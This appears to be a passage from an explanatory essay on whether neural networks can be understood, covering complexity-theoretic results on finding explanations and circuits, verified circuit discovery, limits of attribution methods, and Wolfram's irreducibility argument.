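Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, as the least mental effort needed to understand that function. AlphaZero is a good reason to doubt this. It learned by playing against itself, so its training used no large collection of human data. If its programmers had generated all the random choices in training with a formula, the rules of chess, the training code and the formula would determine every one of its millions of weights. Those three together are much shorter than a list of the weights,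 so the network's Kolmogorov complexity would be small, but reading them would not explain how the network evaluates a position.

These instructions would fit in a small file, and by Kolmogorov's measure the file would be a short, exact description of the trained network. But a grandmaster who read it would learn nothing about why AlphaZero moves a bishop to one square rather than another. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count how long a program runs, and this one would have to repeat the entire training. A low Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't make a network understandable.

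### Finding the smallest reason for a decision

Even if a good short explanation exists, it may be hard to find. Suppose a network takes three pixels, A, B and C, each black or white, and outputs "yes" if A and B are both white or if C is white. When all three are white, C is a sufficient reason for the "yes", because the output stays the same whatever happens to A and B as long as C stays white. A and B together are also a sufficient reason, but a longer one.

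A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason here by trying all eight subsets of the three pixels. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 subsets of pixels, or about 10^236. A machine that tried a billion billion subsets per second would need about 10^218 seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy. For example, a computer can sort a list of names without trying every possible order. Complexity theorists therefore judge difficulty by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem when a computer uses the best possible method. They consider a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every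 case. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer four questions about three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and a perceptron computes a single weighted sum and checks whether it reaches a threshold.

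| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Very hard |
| If only some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Fast | Hardest | Hardest |

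"Hard" means NP-complete, or the equivalent for questions where a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe that "very hard" problems would take too long to solve even with a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly, and that the counting problems marked "hardest" are harder still.

Deep networks are hard to analyse because they can carry out any logical rule. For example, if two inputs are each 0 or 1, a unit that adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. People can therefore build networks that encode difficult puzzles, such as placing as few guards as possible on street corners so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any puzzle of this kind into a network so that finding the smallest input change that reverses the network's decision also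 solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding that change in every network would solve all these puzzles quickly too.

Barceló and colleagues also prove that, if a further unproven assumption holds and the size of the weights is limited, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

### Hard to compute, easy to understand

Barceló and colleagues think their results support the common belief that deep networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. They don't claim that interpretability should be defined by how hard these questions are, and their table contains good reasons not to define it that way.

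Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is NP-complete for decision trees, which many people consider among the easiest models to read. For a perceptron, a computer can find it quickly by ranking the inputs by their contribution to the decision. This works even if the perceptron has 150,528 weights in an order that looks random, though nobody could grasp what such a model measures. We therefore can't judge whether people can understand a model by how hard it is to compute such a reason.

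People also rarely need the smallest reason. In the network with three pixels, someone who starts with all three and discards C first will end up with A and B, because removing either would break the guarantee. This reason has one more pixel than the smallest one, but it is still correct and readable. The method needs only one check per pixel, though each check is a hard problem for a deep network.

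A sufficient reason has to work for every way of filling in the other pixels, even if most of the resulting pictures look like static. We could consider only realistic pictures, but we would then need a way to identify them. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that if a deep network is used for this, explaining even a simple model becomes as hard as explaining a deep network.

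### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Researchers who look for circuits inside a network face a similar search. InceptionV1 has about 5,800 units, so there are about 2^5,800 sets of units that might form a circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of deep network that also forms part of every transformer. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's answer without the other units.

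Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to work for one input, and very hard if it has to work for all inputs. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast approximation methods that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit, or within whatever percentage of its size the user chooses. They also rule out several kinds of fast method that are allowed to fail occasionally. The problem remains intractable even for shallow networks.

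Some useful questions are much easier. A computer can quickly find all the units that respond to one set of pictures and not to another. It can also find a working circuit that contains at least one essential unit:

1. List all the units in some order. With every unit on, the network gives its usual answer. Suppose that with every unit off, it doesn't.
2. Switch off the first half of the list. If the answer stays the same, the point where it breaks must lie further down the list. If it changes, the point must lie in the first half.
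3. Keep halving the part of the list that contains the breaking point until only one unit is left.

For 5,800 units, this takes about 13 checks. The resulting circuit gives the right answer and stops working if you remove the unit at the breaking point, but it may include thousands of units it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time, is better suited to finding circuits like these than minimal ones. This could explain why some published circuits are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

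### Are trained networks the worst case?

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they don't establish that any particular network is hard to analyse. The networks in such proofs encode puzzles, whereas ResNet-50 was trained on photographs by gradient descent, and its structure might make the search easier.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. But that evidence is about the methods, and the microprocessor study showed that poor methods can fail on a system with a simple explanation. Adolfi and colleagues don't recommend giving up. A computer can translate the search for a circuit that works for one input into a standard logic problem, which programs can often solve in practice.

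In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in small image networks and proved that they closely match the full network over a continuous range of pictures. They started with the whole network and removed one unit or filter at a time, as long as the remaining circuit's scores stayed close to the network's. To check this, they joined the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then used a verification program to prove that the two sets of scores stay close for every picture within a small distance of a few sample pictures. The usual method checks only the sample pictures themselves.

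| Pictures | Size of usual circuit | Usual circuits that pass | Size of proven circuit | Time to find proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 units | 19.2% | 15.8 units | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

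The sizes and times are averages. Most of the usual circuits failed on some inputs close to the pictures that the researchers had used to find them, but adding a few filters or units fixed them. So worst-case hardness did not prevent a useful result for these networks. But the method makes a single pass through the network's parts and doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that verification programs still have trouble with state-of-the-art networks.

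Even if ResNet-50 were one of the hard cases, that would not make its decisions incomprehensible in principle. The theorems limit how quickly a computer can find an explanation, and a decision is incomprehensible in principle only if no amount of time would help. A search that took longer than the age of the universe would be impossible in practice, but people might easily understand the explanation if someone found it by luck or insight.

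### Can several explanations be right?

Hadad and colleagues give an example in which the difficulty is choosing between explanations. A toy network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals the second input. It has six parts:

- Part 1 copies the second input.
- Parts 2 and 3 each copy the first input.
- Parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if the two inputs differ, and 0 if they are the same.
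- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts are 1, and 0 otherwise. Part 1 alone gives the right output for all four possible inputs. Parts 2 and 4 together do too, because someone who knows the first input and whether the two inputs differ can work out the second. The two circuits share no parts and suggest different methods, but both match the network perfectly.

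Switching off parts of the full network doesn't show which circuit is the real one, because the network depends on both. Without part 1, the output is always 0, and without part 2, the output is wrong whenever the first input is 1.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks that were small enough for them to test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from possible algorithms instead, more than one matched the network's internal activations. So a circuit that passes the usual tests may not be the only one that does.

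This is a reason to distrust claims to have found *the* explanation of a network, but it doesn't suggest that networks are incomprehensible. The toy network has more than one readable explanation, and one would be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an explanation whose steps match the network's activations at every layer, which would narrow the choice. For the toy network, it could be that parts 2 and 3 cancel out, parts 4 and 5 cancel out, part 6 does nothing, and part 1 is left. If two explanations predict different results for some change to the network, researchers can make the change to find out which is right. If they predict the same results for every possible change, a person can use either one to predict what the network does.

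### When attributions are no better than guessing

Other impossibility results concern attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output and often present the numbers as a heatmap. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the network's output for a picture and for a reference picture, such as a black one. They are also linear, so if a model is the sum of two functions, each part's contribution to the model's output is the sum of its contributions to the outputs of the two functions.

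In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with these two properties can do no better than random guessing on some questions about sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks. One such question is whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

Two models with a single input *x* show how this can happen. The reference value is 0, and the actual input is 1.

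| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Contribution of *x* | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3*x* − 2*x*² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

A complete method has to give *x* a contribution of 1 in both models. But a slight increase in *x* raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so nobody could tell from the contribution whether the output will rise or fall.

Running each model once more, at 1.1, is enough to answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. Their theorem limits what people can learn from a particular kind of summary, and it doesn't apply to explanations that use other information, such as a traced circuit.

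### Computations without shortcuts

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram makes a more general argument. He calls a computation irreducible if nobody can predict its result without in effect carrying out every step. In 2024, he claimed that training a network mostly selects computations that happen to work, and that there is usually no human-readable account of how they work. He compared this to building a wall from irregular stones that happen to fit together, instead of from bricks.

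Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than ordinary neural networks. Each is a grid of cells that follow one of a few simple rules. He trained them by changing the rules at random and keeping changes that didn't make the result worse. The systems learned tasks such as producing a pattern that dies out after a chosen number of steps. Different runs found different solutions, and most looked intricate, with no mechanism he could identify.

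These experiments show that a simple training process can produce working systems that look incomprehensible, but a system can look irreducible and still have a shortcut. The formula for population growth in the discussion of weather gives values that seem to jump around unpredictably, yet there is a direct way to calculate any of them:

value after *n* steps = sin²(2^*n* × arcsin √(starting value))

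For a starting value of 0.51 and ten steps, this gives about 0.53, the same result as working through all ten steps. Someone who saw only the list of values would probably never suspect this shortcut.

Researchers have also found methods that people can understand inside trained networks, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network had learned, without being programmed to, to convert the numbers into angles and combine them using trigonometric formulas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as evidence that some networks learn genuine algorithms, and their principle of explanatory optimism is close to the opposite of Wolfram's claim.

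Neither side has a proof. The successes show that training can produce readable computations, but arithmetic is an orderly task, and the curve detectors are a small part of InceptionV1. A network could combine readable parts with others that resemble Wolfram's irregular stones.

An irreducible computation can still be understood. Appel and Haken understood their program, even though they had to run it to learn the result. Wolfram's argument counts against human understanding only if the network's method, not just its result, has no short description.

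### Proofs that nobody can check by hand

Appel and Haken's proof led philosophers to ask whether people can know a theorem if nobody can check its proof step by step. As Duede and Davey recount, Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that such knowledge depends on the claim that carefully written programs are reliable. Only experience can support that claim, so he concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental.

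Tyler Burge disagreed and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may remember having proved an earlier step and carry on without first running an experiment to check that their memory is reliable, though they would stop trusting it if they had a reason to. In Burge's view, Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning. He contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. Others might trust the genius because of a good track record, but they would not share the genius's reasons.

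Duede and Davey agree with Burge and think a trained network is more like the genius. But they describe a way for people to gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque network. The network has to output a proof in small formal steps, and an ordinary program that mathematicians understand then checks every step. People can know the theorem is true even if the proof is too long to read and they have no idea how the network found it.

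Similarly, people can inspect a circuit of about 19 filters that Hadad and colleagues found, while a computer proves that it matches the full network for infinitely many pictures. The proof establishes how closely the two agree, but doesn't explain why the circuit's calculations favour "cat". To understand that, somebody still has to work out what the filters detect and how they combine.
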